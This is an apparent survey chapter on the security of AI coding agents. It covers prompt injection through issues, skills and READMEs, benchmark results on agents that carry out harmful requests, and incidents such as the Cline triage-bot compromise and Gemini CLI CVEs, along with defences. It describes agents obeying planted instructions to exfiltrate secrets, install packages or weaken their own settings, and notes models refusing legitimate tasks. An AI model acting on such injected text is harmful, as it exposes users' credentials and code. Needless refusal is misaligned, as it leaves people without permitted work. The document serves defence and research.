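Coding makes it harder to separate instructions from data because an agent often should act on what it reads. A README contains build instructions, and an error message may include the command that fixes the error. A user who asks an agent to fix an issue is asking it to act on text a stranger wrote, within limits the user rarely states. An agent that ignored every instruction outside the user's prompt would resist most injections but couldn't do much work.

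Hidden instructions are often legitimate. Two-thirds of the cases Nakibly and Babo found came from projects coordinating their own agents, for example by leaving a note that one agent had already claimed a task. But anyone who can comment can imitate such a note, and an agent can't tell a real note from a fake one by the text alone.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

An attacker can use prompt injection to steal data only when the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted text that can carry the attacker's instructions, and can send data out. Security writers often call this combination the "lethal trifecta".

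A coding agent that runs unrestricted on a developer's machine has all three. Such an agent can leak a secret without an obvious upload, by including the secret in the address of a web page it requests, a comment on an issue or a commit it pushes.

Claude Code had a flaw of this kind, CVE-2025-55284, in versions before 1.0.4 because its list of commands that could run without approval was too broad. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-55284 Detail*, an attacker who got untrusted content into a session could make Claude Code read a file and send its contents over the network without the user confirming either step. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, written by the researcher who found the flaw, says the data could include API keys and leave through DNS requests, which computers normally use to look up a site's address. The flaw has a CVSS score of 7.1. Anthropic fixed it in early June 2025 and distributed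 the fix through automatic updates.

Anthropic could correct the list, but the combination remains whenever a user gives an agent secrets and an open network. Removing network access is often easiest, because the agent has to read the project but many tasks need no downloads. This protects only against theft, not against deleted files or a backdoor in the project's code.

### What each tool does

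The open-source tools take very different approaches:

| Tool | Measure | What it relies on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | Blocks network access for commands by default | The operating system | Injected text still reaches the model and can affect the workspace |
| Gemini CLI | Loads a project's context files only if the folder is trusted | Code in the harness | Files the agent opens later, and everything in a trusted folder |
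| Hermes | Scans context files and blocks suspicious ones | Code in the harness | Wording that the scanner doesn't recognise |
| OpenHands | Marks text from the repository as untrusted | The model | Any injection that the model follows anyway |
| Pi | Warns that it can't prevent injection through context files | The user | Injection through every route |

Codex's network block is the only one of these measures that still helps after the model has followed an injected instruction. It blocks network connections from every sandboxed command, so it doesn't depend on detecting the attack. But it doesn't cover local MCP servers or commands that an allow rule lets run outside the sandbox, and it doesn't stop hostile text from reaching the model.

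Gemini CLI also enforces its rule in code, so clever wording can't get an untrusted project's context file loaded automatically. But the user has to decide whether to trust the folder, often before reading the file. Refusing trust also doesn't protect against the project's other text, because an agent asked to explain the project will open its README anyway.

Hermes's scanner can block a bad context file even in a project the user trusts, but an attacker may get past it by rephrasing an instruction or writing it in another language. Nakibly and Babo similarly searched a month of GitHub text for 3,721 suspicious phrases. After they removed output from review tools and text by repository owners, 123 matches remained, of which 116 were false alarms. Many of these came from people discussing prompt injection or testing defences against it. Context files are a narrower target, so Hermes may raise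 fewer false alarms, but it can still miss unfamiliar wording.

OpenHands added its warning after researchers reported that malicious skills could make it run harmful code. With the warning, OpenHands refused all three attacks that had previously worked. Three cases are too few to show how well the warning works in general, and the result depends on the model following it.

A harness could also filter text by author. Nakibly and Babo recommend removing hidden text written by outsiders but keeping hidden text written by the project's own members and bots. The harness could enforce this rule in code before the model reads anything, and projects could still leave hidden notes for their agents. The rule wouldn't protect against visible instructions or hidden text posted from a compromised maintainer's account.

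### Malicious issues

*IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026) tested whether coding agents would carry out harmful requests inside otherwise ordinary bug reports. The agents tested were Codex Desktop, Cursor and Claude Code, using the models GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The researchers started with six genuine issues from two Python projects and produced 696 malicious variants. They ran each variant in six combinations of agent and model. Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents* gives the total: the agents carried out the harmful action in 2,776 of 4,176 runs, or 66.5%. *IssueTrojanBench and Malicious Issue Requests*, a summary on Daniel Vaughan's Codex blog, breaks the results down by type of attack:

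| Harmful request | Carried out |
|---|---|
| Install a disguised package | 96.6% |
| Weaken the agent's own settings or guidance | 84.7% |
| Leave a hidden script that contacts the attacker | 59.8% |
| Overload the machine with processes | 24.9% |

The requests most similar to everyday development work succeeded most often. Agents routinely install packages, so a bug report that asks for one more dependency doesn't stand out. A request to start thousands of processes is more conspicuous because few bug fixes require that.

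Changes to an agent's instruction files can outlast the session because the harness loads those files again next time. Codex CLI write-protects `.codex` but not AGENTS.md, so AGENTS.md is worth checking along with the code after an agent has worked on a stranger's issue.

The request succeeded 72.2% of the time whether it was in the issue itself, a comment, a PDF, a website or source code, but only 16.7% of the time when it was in an image's alternative text. A harness that filters issue text but lets the agent open linked documents would therefore leave most of the problem in place.

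In 82.9% of the 1,400 runs where the agents resisted, the model refused outright, and in the rest it treated the source as untrustworthy. The harnesses blocked nothing. Singh and colleagues also put markers around outside text to show the model that it was data, but the harmful actions still went ahead. OpenHands had a better result with a written warning, but it came from only three attacks, so Singh and colleagues' result carries more weight and is a reason not to rely on marking.

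Sandboxes can still limit the damage from harmful actions, which the benchmark doesn't measure because it counts only the actions. For example, a hidden script can't contact an attacker from a sandbox without network access. But a sandbox that lets an agent edit the project also lets it weaken a context file there.

The model made a large difference. Codex Desktop carried out 84.8% of the requests with GPT-5.3 Codex and 73.6% with GPT-5.4. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 carried out 41.1%. These rates come from variations on six issues, with one developer prompt, so they don't predict how often an agent would fail on issues in general.

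### Poisoned skills

A developer who installs a stranger's skill gives its author a way to instruct the agent. Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, generated 1,070 malicious skills from 81 handwritten ones. They hid the harmful parts in examples and templates, which agents tend to copy as they work, instead of writing them as direct orders. They then tested every skill in eight combinations of agent and model:

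| Agent | Model | Wrote or ran harmful code | Ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.5% | 2.3% |
| Claude Code | GLM-4.7 | 16.8% | 2.4% |
| Claude Code | MiniMax-M2.5 | 20.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenHands | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.0% | 10.7% |
| OpenHands | GLM-4.7 | 33.5% | 27.1% |
| OpenHands | MiniMax-M2.5 | 27.0% | 25.5% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 11.6% | 3.8% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0% | 4.2% |

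The Codex row understates how often the tool wrote or ran harmful code, because Qu and colleagues included in the total the 61% of runs that ended in technical errors. Codex wrote or ran harmful code in about 30% of the runs that finished. OpenHands with MiniMax-M2.5 had a similar error rate, and its figure rises to about 76% when failed runs are excluded.

Direct instructions were much less effective at getting agents to run harmful code than harmful code hidden in examples. With Claude Code and Sonnet 4.6, none of 1,070 direct instructions led the agent to run harmful code. Training a model to refuse suspicious instructions therefore doesn't prevent it from copying harmful code that looks like part of a normal example.

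The harness also mattered. GLM-4.7 ran harmful code from 26 skills in Claude Code and 290 in OpenHands. Claude Code's extra checks seem to have helped even Sonnet 4.6, the strongest model in the comparison, which ran harmful code from 25 skills in Claude Code and 115 in OpenHands. Qu and colleagues argue that the harness is nearly irrelevant for a strongly trained model, because only five skills that Sonnet refused in Claude Code ran in OpenHands. But that count leaves out skills for which Sonnet wrote harmful code in Claude Code but didn't run it, and most of the increase must have come from those.

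The researchers reported four vulnerabilities, one in each agent, and the vendors confirmed them all. Two led to fixes. OpenHands added the warning, and Gemini CLI, which had automatically trusted project folders in headless mode, tightened its permissions. The paper doesn't list affected or fixed versions. In each case, the harness checks whether an action is permitted but not what it is for. For example, a sandbox lets an agent write package settings in the workspace but can't detect that those settings will make later installations fetch packages from an attacker.

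Scanning skills before installation would have caught most of these attacks. An automated scanner flagged 90.7% of the malicious skills, and only 27 of the 1,070 got past both the scanner and the models' refusals. Using several models would also help, since only 17 skills got past all three models in Claude Code. But attackers can test their skills against the same scanners and models, so these checks would probably catch fewer attacks once they became common.

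*Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found much higher rates for Gemini CLI and Qwen Code. The researchers had six language models turn 471 harmful shell commands into 2,826 skills that looked harmless. Over 5,629 completed runs, Gemini CLI tried to run the harmful command about 96% of the time and Qwen Code 72% to 74%. The agents explicitly refused on safety grounds in only 1.99% of all runs.

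The figure for Qwen Code is less certain. Three language models judged whether each attack had succeeded, and on Qwen Code's runs they agreed no more often than they would by chance. Yang and colleagues warn that a single judge could have been wrong by more than twenty percentage points. They checked the final method against human labels, and the two agreed closely.

Qu and colleagues hid harmful code in the documentation of skills, and Gemini CLI ran it for 4.2% of them. Yang and colleagues presented a harmful command as a normal step in using the skill, and Gemini CLI tried to run it in about 96% of runs. Neither figure is a general failure rate for Gemini CLI, because the studies used different attacks and only the first checked whether the code ran, while the second counted attempts. The second attack is also easier to carry out, since the attacker only has to make the step sound routine.

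### Skill registries

Developers can find skills in public registries, much as they find packages on npm. Qu and colleagues counted more than 631,000 skills on one marketplace, SkillsMP, which required no security review. Because many agents support the same skill format, a malicious skill can threaten users of several tools.

Yang and colleagues cite two surveys of skill registries. One tested the behaviour of 98,380 skills and confirmed that 157 were malicious, about one in 630. The other found critical security flaws in 13.4% of skills on ClawHub, the registry for the assistant OpenClaw, as well as active malware campaigns there. The 13.4% is not a rate of malicious skills, since a critical flaw can be the author's mistake.

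Even one malicious skill in 630 is a serious risk for a developer who installs dozens, and attackers can copy the name of a popular skill to attract more users. Before installing a skill, a developer should read its scripts as well as its description and try it in a container without credentials.

### Reviewing and testing a hostile repository

An agent can run an attacker's program while checking whether unfamiliar code is safe, as AI Now Institute's Friendly Fire demonstration shows. The researchers added a disguised harmful program and misleading documentation to a copy of an open-source library, then asked Claude Code and Codex to test the library's security. Both agents ran the program without asking the user.

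Claude Code was in auto mode and Codex was using Auto-review, so both had a model reviewing some actions. The attack didn't need hooks, MCP servers or project settings, so a stricter trust dialog wouldn't have prevented it.

The researchers designed the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it also worked unchanged on Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In some runs, Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8 detected something wrong with the added files but still ran the program. AI Now says it repeated the attack successfully many times but doesn't give a success rate, so the demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not how reliable it is. The researchers informed Anthropic and OpenAI, although the finding falls outside both companies' disclosure policies.

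AI Now didn't try to escape from a sandbox. Codex's default sandbox would limit what an attacker's program could do, whereas Claude Code's is off unless the user turns it on. Sandboxes have flaws too, as AI Now points out, but having to exploit one makes an attack harder.

The institute advises against letting an agent read untrusted data if the agent can run arbitrary code or reach critical systems. That makes sense for a power company, but it would rule out most uses of a coding agent. A disposable virtual machine without credentials is a more practical safeguard for most developers.

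The risk also depends on what the developer asks for. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, planted code that tried to send a secret to a test server in 20 real projects. They then gave Codex with GPT-5.4 ordinary tasks in 1,920 runs:

| Task | Secret sent |
|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% |

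An agent tends to inspect a project's configuration when installing it, but simply executes the test files when running the tests. It also warned the user less often when running tests. In one project, the agent spotted the harmful code while setting up the environment but ran similar code without comment when asked to run the tests.

Zhu and colleagues let the agents perform every action without approval. Adding security rules to the agents' guidance produced more warnings but did not clearly reduce successful attacks, often because the warning came after the code had run. Codex's default network block should have stopped the network transfers in these attacks, even when the model did not detect anything wrong.

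### Whether newer models resist better

Newer models are fairly good at resisting the attacks that people have posted on GitHub. Nakibly and Babo tested all 43 attacks on five recent models, with each model acting as the kind of agent the attacker had targeted. The tools were fake, so the attacks could do no harm.

| Model | Followed the attack, of 43 | Gave no answer | Pointed out the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
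| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 16 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 0 | 3 |

With the hidden text removed, no model performed any of the attackers' actions. But each model answered each attack only once, so the true failure rate could still be several percent. The test also recorded only each model's first response, so it could have missed attacks that need several steps.

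GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, did worst. It also followed the hidden README instructions in Li's tests. Small models are cheap to run on large volumes of text, so developers may be tempted to use them to read issues filed by strangers, where resistance to such instructions matters most.

Attacks designed for a particular agent are harder to resist. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in Codex both had higher failure rates than Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, and that GPT-5.5 was not clearly better than GPT-5.4. In October, *Trojan Horse* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reported that tailored repository poisoning still succeeded in 65% to 75% of cases, depending on the harness. Trajectory Labs' tests of newer Claude models were more encouraging, but they used attacks optimised against an older Claude model.

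Models, especially Claude models, have therefore become better at resisting simple injections, but there is much less evidence that they have improved against an attacker who adapts. These studies used different attacks, tools and definitions of success, so their rates can't be combined into a trend.

When a model refuses outright, the attacker doesn't get the secret, but the legitimate task doesn't get done either. Claude Opus 5.5 gave no answer to 22 of the 43 GitHub items, and to 6 even after Nakibly and Babo removed the hidden text. A stranger could use such refusals to stop an agent from working on an issue.

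## Agents running unattended in build pipelines

A build pipeline is a set of jobs that a server runs automatically when something happens in a repository, such as a new commit. In GitHub Actions, GitHub's pipeline service, a file called a workflow defines the jobs, and a temporary machine called a runner carries them out. Projects first used pipelines to test and publish code. Many now also use them to run coding agents that review pull requests or triage (sort and label) issues.

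### What changes without a user

In headless mode, nobody can answer an approval prompt, so the harness or the workflow's author has to decide in advance what the agent may do. The trust dialog doesn't appear either. Help Net Security reports that an outsider's pull request could therefore define an MCP server, which Claude Code's official GitHub Action would start with access to the runner's credentials. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-47751* (2026), version 1.0.74 of the action restores the project's Claude and MCP settings from the pull request's target branch before starting Claude Code.

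On a public repository, anyone with an account can usually write text that the agent reads. CyberScoop's *More evidence your AI agents can be turned against you* reports that the security company Aikido found that workflows for Google's, Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools regularly put such text into prompts. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026), which examined 1,033 AI-assisted actions, describes two ways this causes harm. The text can influence how the agent uses its tools, or pass through the agent's answer into a later script. A sandbox around the agent doesn't help in the second case, because the script runs outside it.

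The runner is disposable, so a mistaken deletion matters much less there than on a developer's laptop. Stolen credentials are a greater risk, because a runner often holds a GitHub token and an API key for the model, and sometimes the keys for publishing the project's releases. Someone who steals a publishing key can send malicious code to everyone who installs the software.

Some attacks on agents don't require a stolen key. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven attack scenarios in live GitHub workflows built on four AI providers' tools. Some scenarios involved stealing credentials, while others involved manipulating the agent's judgement or making the agent unavailable. Two attacks through configuration files also worked on GitLab and Hugging Face, so moving a project off GitHub doesn't solve the problem.

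### What each tool does when nobody can answer

| Tool | What happens to an action that would normally need approval | What still limits the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | Fails if the sandbox blocks it | Read-only sandbox by default |
| Gemini CLI with `--yolo` | Runs | The workflow's tool allowlist, from version 0.39.1 |
| OpenCode | Fails according to its documentation, unless the user adds `--auto` | "Deny" rules |
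| Cline in Act mode | Runs | No allowlist |
| Continue | Runs if it is a shell command | "Deny" rules |
| Claude Code | Fails | Permissions saved earlier can let it run |

Codex has the safest default of the open-source tools. OpenAI's *Non-interactive mode* says that `codex exec`, the headless command, runs in a read-only sandbox unless a flag grants more access. OpenAI recommends full access only in a controlled environment, such as an isolated runner, but isolation doesn't protect credentials stored on the runner itself.

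Codex's allow rules remain a risk because they bypass even the read-only sandbox. The `--ignore-rules` flag skips both the user's and the project's rules. Using the flag makes sense for a job that reads public text, unless the job relies on rules that forbid commands.

Cline and Continue are much more permissive. Li tested both in their permissive headless modes, with two models. The attacks had their intended effect in all nine trials with GPT-5.6 Luna and in six of nine with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In the other three, the model didn't call the shell, so neither tool stopped an attack. Continue did block a command that an explicit rule denied.

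Sources disagree about OpenCode. Barbaste and colleagues, who studied its source code in July, found that headless runs reject every action that would need approval. Li's November study of version 2.3.0 lists them as allowed. OpenCode's *Intro* presents `opencode run` as the command for scripts and build jobs, and the documentation for both major versions makes automatic approval optional:

- In version 1, OpenCode describes `--auto` as approving everything that no rule explicitly denies.
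- In version 2, OpenCode says the same option approves each request once without saving the approval, and "deny" rules still apply.

Headless runs are probably meant to refuse requests, since this option would have little purpose if they approved requests without it. Li may have tested with the option on, or version 2.3.0 may not behave as documented.

OpenCode's defaults require approval for so few actions that a headless run that refuses every request can still read a credentials file elsewhere on the runner. Anyone using OpenCode on public text should keep credentials off the runner and write explicit "deny" rules, which apply with or without `--auto`.

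When Claude Code runs unattended, it refuses actions that need approval unless an earlier session saved permission for them. In every control run in *When Answering Is Administering* (2026), headless sessions refused to write a project file or read a file in another folder. After an earlier session had saved the relevant permission, each action succeeded in 6 of 6 runs. A build server that keeps settings between jobs can therefore allow more than its workflow file suggests.

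### Cline's triage bot and cline@2.3.0

On December 21, 2025, Cline's developers added a workflow in which Claude Code read each new issue on Cline's GitHub repository. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), any GitHub user could trigger the workflow, and Claude had access to a shell. Instructions hidden in an issue's title could therefore make Claude run commands on the runner.

The triage job could read the repository and write to issues, but it couldn't push code. However, it shared a cache with the nightly release job, which held the keys for publishing Cline. An attacker who controlled the triage job could replace files in the cache, and the release job would later run them.

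Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, but Cline didn't act on the report. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* reports that an account it attributes to the attacker opened and closed test issues on January 31. Khan made the flaw public on February 9, and Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes.

Cline then began replacing its publishing keys but deleted the wrong npm token. The exposed token stayed active and didn't appear on npm's management page. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, someone used it to publish cline@2.3.0. The program was identical to the previous release, but an added installation script installed OpenClaw, the general assistant, on the user's machine.

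Cline published a clean version, 2.4.0, at 11:23 a.m. and, according to GitLab's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), deprecated 2.3.0 seven minutes later. The bad release had been available for about eight hours. It affected only people who installed Cline's command-line version from npm during that time, not users of the editor extensions. Cline tells anyone who has 2.3.0 to update and to remove OpenClaw if they don't want it.

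Cline calls the impact low because the program the attacker chose, OpenClaw, is legitimate, but the attacker could have used the same token to publish a version that stole keys. Cline explains how an attacker could have obtained the token but doesn't establish when it was stolen. It credits Khan with finding signs of compromise in the nightly jobs.

Cline's repairs address each stage of the attack. It removed the AI triage workflows and says any future automation will be read-only, with no shell. Jobs that handle publishing keys no longer use the shared cache. Cline also stopped using long-lived npm tokens, and each release now carries a signed record of the commit and workflow that produced it. StepSecurity found that the unauthorised release stood out because it came from a user account and had no such record. When Cline replaces a credential, it must now test that the old one no longer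 works.

### From a Gemini CLI issue to a Google Cloud project

Google also used its own agent to triage issues on the Gemini CLI repository. On April 24, 2026, it published an advisory, with the maximum CVSS score of 10.0, about the tool's headless mode. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) describes two flaws. Gemini CLI trusted project folders automatically, as the skill-poisoning study also found, so a stranger's pull request could supply settings that ran code. With `--yolo`, it ignored detailed allowlists, so a workflow meant to permit only `echo` permitted every shell command.

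Google released fixes for both flaws in Gemini CLI 0.39.1 and 0.40.0-preview.3, and in version 0.1.22 of run-gemini-cli, its official GitHub Action. Corgea's *Gemini CLI* lists the later identifier CVE-2026-12537. *My Agentic Trust Issues* (Lisichkin, 2026) reported that an outsider could have used a public issue to compromise the whole repository, which had more than 101,000 stars.

The fix didn't protect Google's own triage workflow. Gemini CLI had moved its allowlist to a new setting, but the workflow still used the old one. *A WIF Of Fresh Access* (Lisichkin, 2026) found that version 0.46.0 ignored the old setting. Without a valid allowlist, `--yolo` let the agent use any tool, including an unrestricted shell. It would have been safer for Gemini CLI to stop with an error, as Codex does for its retired `untrusted` policy.

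An attacker could open an issue with hidden instructions. If the agent followed them, it could run a command that read a Google Cloud credentials file on the runner and sent it to the attacker. The attacker could then act as the workflow's service account, an account meant for programs. Google's setup script had given this account permission to impersonate every other service account in the same cloud project, including one with the Editor role, which gives broad power to change a project.

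Lisichkin tested the attack chain in a copy of the workflow, with a weaker system prompt so that the agent would reliably attempt the command. The test shows that the configuration was unsafe, but it doesn't measure how often Gemini would have followed the instructions in the issue. A Google employee confirmed that the real service account had the excessive permission.

Google said the affected project was a sandbox used only for Gemini CLI's triage automation, which limits the direct damage. But the official instructions for run-gemini-cli included the setup script, so other organisations may have given their own service accounts the same permission.

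Lisichkin reported the chain on June 11, and Google had addressed the main issue by June 17. Google confirmed the fix on August 14, three days before Lisichkin published. Google tightened the agent's tool limits, configured Gemini CLI to ignore the login file, and changed the script so the permission covers only one service account. The tool limits probably matter more than the ignore rule, because a shell command may still read an ignored file. The new script doesn't remove permissions the old one granted, so organisations that ran the old version should check their projects.

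### Black Hat 2026

On August 5, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on three coding agents at the Black Hat USA security conference. He had tested each agent in its vendor's own GitHub repository with the default configuration. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) points out that the vendors couldn't blame the results on user error.

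| Agent | What failed | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A supposedly harmless Git option could run a program; later attacks used pre-approved reading commands and a pre-approved website | Anthropic released several patches and assigned CVE-2026-54316 |
| Gemini CLI | A command could read secrets from the process that started it, although Gemini CLI had removed them from the command's own environment | Google rated the flaw 10.0 and changed how headless mode handles trust |
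| Codex | One agent run could write instructions into AGENTS.md for a later run with more authority | OpenAI separated the runs into isolated jobs and documented AGENTS.md as untrusted input |

Anthropic's patches show how hard it is to protect secrets by removing tools. After Anthropic removed shell access, Meged used read commands that needed no approval. He later got secrets out through public download counters on Hugging Face, a site Claude Code could contact without approval. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD* says CVE-2026-54316 affected Claude Code before version 2.1.163. An agent with no valuable secrets in its job would have had little to leak through these routes.

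Witts reports that the vendors have patched all the flaws, but Underhill (2026) notes in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* that other organisations may have copied the same kind of workflow. This matters most for Codex, because OpenAI's fix changed only its own workflow.

Limiting who can start an agent helps, but the permission check can fail. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, June 1, 2026) described a flaw in Claude Code's GitHub Action that could compromise any repository using the workflow, including Anthropic's. *Lessons from the Claude Code GitHub Action RCE* (2026) traces the flaw to the function that checks for write permission and says an attacker could steal secrets and push code. Attackers had exploited related misconfigurations before RyotaK published.

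### Limiting what a misled agent can do

Pipeline defences work best when their designers assume that an attacker's text will sometimes control the agent. The workflow then has to limit the job's access, whatever the agent does.

| Defence | Where it is in use | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only token | GitHub Agentic Workflows, by default | Leaks of anything the token can read |
| No publishing keys within reach of public text | Cline's repaired pipeline | Misuse of any credential that remains |
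| Separate jobs for reading and acting | GitHub Agentic Workflows; OpenAI's repaired issue workflow | Attacks through shared files, accounts or output |
| Reviewed code and settings only | Claude Code's action, for its own project settings | Instructions in the pull request's other files |

GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system for running coding agents in GitHub Actions, combines two of these defences. According to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026), the agent has read-only access by default, and separate jobs with their own permissions make any changes. But these protections don't cover write permissions the workflow's author grants directly or custom jobs the author adds.

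A read-only token protects the code from changes but doesn't keep it private. Levi's *GitLost* describes how a public issue could make a GitHub agentic workflow reveal data from private repositories in the same organisation. A token used for issue triage should cover only the public repository that received the issue.

Leaving publishing keys out of the agent's job is not enough to keep secrets out of its reach, as Cline's shared cache showed. GitHub's standard checkout step can also leave a token on the runner's disk. Google disabled this behavior in the Gemini CLI workflow after Lisichkin's first report, but the cloud login file was still there. The agent also needs a key to pay for its model. A proxy can keep that key out of the agent's reach, as Docker Sandboxes does, and a spending limit reduces the cost of misuse.

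Splitting an agent's work into separate jobs helps only if the job that reads untrusted input can't control the job that acts. Google's Agent Development Kit repository had one agent for public issues and another, with more authority, for maintainers. Cybersecurity News' *A Malicious GitHub Issue Could Turn Google's AI Agent* (2026) reports that Pillar found a way to attack the maintainers' agent through the public one. According to Aviatrix, the public agent could trigger the privileged one because both the workflow and its authorisation check trusted the project's bot account. Google removed three workflows in August.

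A triage bot is safest when the agent passes on only a label from a fixed list, which ordinary code checks before applying. The separate job that applies the label should start with a fresh copy of the repository and ignore everything else the agent wrote. Code review needs a longer answer, but the job that receives it can post it as a comment without running any of it or treating it as permission to merge.

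Agents that build or test pull requests are safer if they run only after a maintainer has reviewed the changes, with another review for each new commit. Requiring review doesn't help with issue triage, where the attacker's text isn't in a commit, and it removes much of the benefit of automatic code review.

Claude Code's action takes its project settings from the base branch but still reads the proposed code. Since version 0.39.1, Gemini CLI has ignored a project's settings in headless mode unless the workflow's author sets a variable that marks the folder as trusted. In its advisory, Google tells authors to set this variable even for workflows that handle untrusted input, after following its hardening guidance. But if such a workflow checks out a stranger's pull request, the variable lets Gemini CLI load the stranger's settings. It is safer to check out the base branch and give the agent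 the proposed changes as text.

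## What vulnerability counts and comparison tables show

Researchers have found security flaws in nearly every coding agent they have examined closely. Published vulnerability counts and ratings depend at least as much on who looked for flaws, and how, as on which agent is safer. The agent with the fewest reported flaws or the best rating is therefore not necessarily the safest.

### Three counts of vulnerabilities

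Li counted 171 public advisories, after removing duplicates, about ways to bypass an agent's approval of shell commands. They date from July 2025 to October 2026. Of these, 113 were in OpenClaw and 58 in ten other products, including Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, Roo Code and Mistral Vibe. Li doesn't divide the 58 by product. An agent can have this kind of flaw without having an advisory about it, since OpenCode, Cline, Continue and Qwen Code aren't among the ten but all wrongly allowed harmful commands in Li's own tests.

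Two researchers at Palo Alto Networks counted their own reports to vendors instead. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman, in *Bad Vibes*, a talk at the Black Hat Asia 2026 conference, said they had made more than 81 reports before they stopped counting, and that 18 of the flaws had CVE numbers. The reports cover unapproved commands, access to protected files and sandbox escapes. These are the combined totals for seven tools with public source code, with Claude Code and Cursor for comparison:

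| Tool | Reports | CVE numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | 6 | 0 |
| Roo Code | 3 | 2 |
| Cline | 2 | 2 |
| OpenCode | 1 | 1 |
| Kilo Code | 1 | 1 |
| Crush | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Code | 14 | 3 |
| Cursor | 13 | 3 |

Rankings by number of reports and by CVE numbers are both weak evidence of how secure the first seven tools are. Codex looks worst by number of reports, but it and Gemini CLI look best by CVE numbers. Three of Codex's ten reports and two of Gemini CLI's six were sandbox escapes, which OpenCode and Cline can't have because they have no sandbox.

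All seven CVE numbers in the first seven rows were only reserved at the time of the talk. Their entries weren't public, so a search of the CVE catalogue would not have found these flaws. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman say that most large vendors fixed flaws quickly but were slow to assign numbers. They warn that an agent with few CVEs probably has more than a few vulnerabilities.

Enyioha's *37 Vulnerabilities Exposed Across 15 AI IDEs*, an account of a conference talk from March 2026, reports that the security company Mindgard found 37 flaws in more than 15 tools. Mindgard's own page about the talk, *Vibe Check* (2026), names several of the products but gives no total. Neither source lists the number of flaws in each product.

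The three counts can't be added together. Li counted public advisories about one type of flaw, whoever found it, while the other two teams counted their own findings across several types. Some flaws may appear in more than one count.

### OpenClaw's hundreds of advisories

OpenClaw, the general assistant people use through messaging apps, accounts for two-thirds of Li's inventory. It has had many serious flaws, but its total is also high because many people were looking for them. Its GitHub repository gained more than 200,000 stars within weeks of the project's relaunch under that name in January 2026, before the project had a mature process for handling security reports.

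A better process for publishing flaws made OpenClaw's security record look worse. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) covers 470 advisories from January 31 to April 15. A coordinated audit produced the first 73 by mid-February. Another 150 followed in the last twelve days of that month, before developers had finished merging the fixes for the first group. The remaining 247 came in March and April, as more researchers joined and the disclosure process matured. By May 15 the project had published 602 advisories, according to *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026).

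Many of the 470 OpenClaw advisories also concerned parts that a terminal coding agent doesn't have. Just over half were about either the central server that connects OpenClaw's components or its links to the 15 messaging services it supports. Only 77 concerned its rules for approving commands, the part most comparable to the checkers in Codex or OpenCode.

A count also gives every flaw the same weight. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25253* describes a flaw in OpenClaw versions before 2026.1.29, with a CVSS score of 8.8. Those versions could connect to an address supplied in a link and send it an access token without asking the user. NIST's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), published on February 1, links to research on how a single click could let an attacker run code.

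Whether a flaw gets a CVE number can depend on who is willing to do the paperwork. In *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking*, Gooding (2026) reported in March that OpenClaw had published more than 200 GitHub advisories in about three weeks. VulnCheck, a company that can assign CVE numbers, listed 170 advisories without one and offered to evaluate them. One OpenClaw maintainer replied that GitHub's numbers were "fine at this stage". MITRE, which manages the CVE system, objected that the process VulnCheck had used was meant for individual vulnerabilities, not for everything from one supplier.

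flyingpenguin's *OpenClaw is Cooked*, a critical blog post, found that VulnCheck had assigned 376 of OpenClaw's 413 CVE records. Those assignments greatly increased the CVE total, even where the flaws were already public. CVE records still matter because many companies' scanners search only for CVEs and miss flaws that have only a GitHub advisory.

Vulnerability counts for the same project can differ between sources. *ASTELD* (2026) reports that public trackers listed more than 100 advisories and more than 10 CVEs in the five months after OpenClaw became popular, while vendors' summaries gave larger totals because they grouped records differently. Gooding describes another tracker whose developer began listing the version that fixed each flaw after researchers pointed out that people could mistake advisory counts for counts of unpatched flaws.

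Vendors also disagree about what counts as a vulnerability. Cursor assigned a CVE number when an approved MCP server's command could change without a new approval prompt. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI closed similar reports, so the same kind of behaviour adds to Cursor's total but not to theirs.

A flaw in a widely used agent puts more people at risk than a similar flaw in a little-used one, but researchers are also more likely to find it. *ASTELD* cites estimates of about 500,000 OpenClaw installations reachable from the internet, more than 15,000 of them directly exploitable through known flaws. Dividing the number of advisories by the number of users would not correct for the extra attention that popular agents receive or for differences in what vendors publish.

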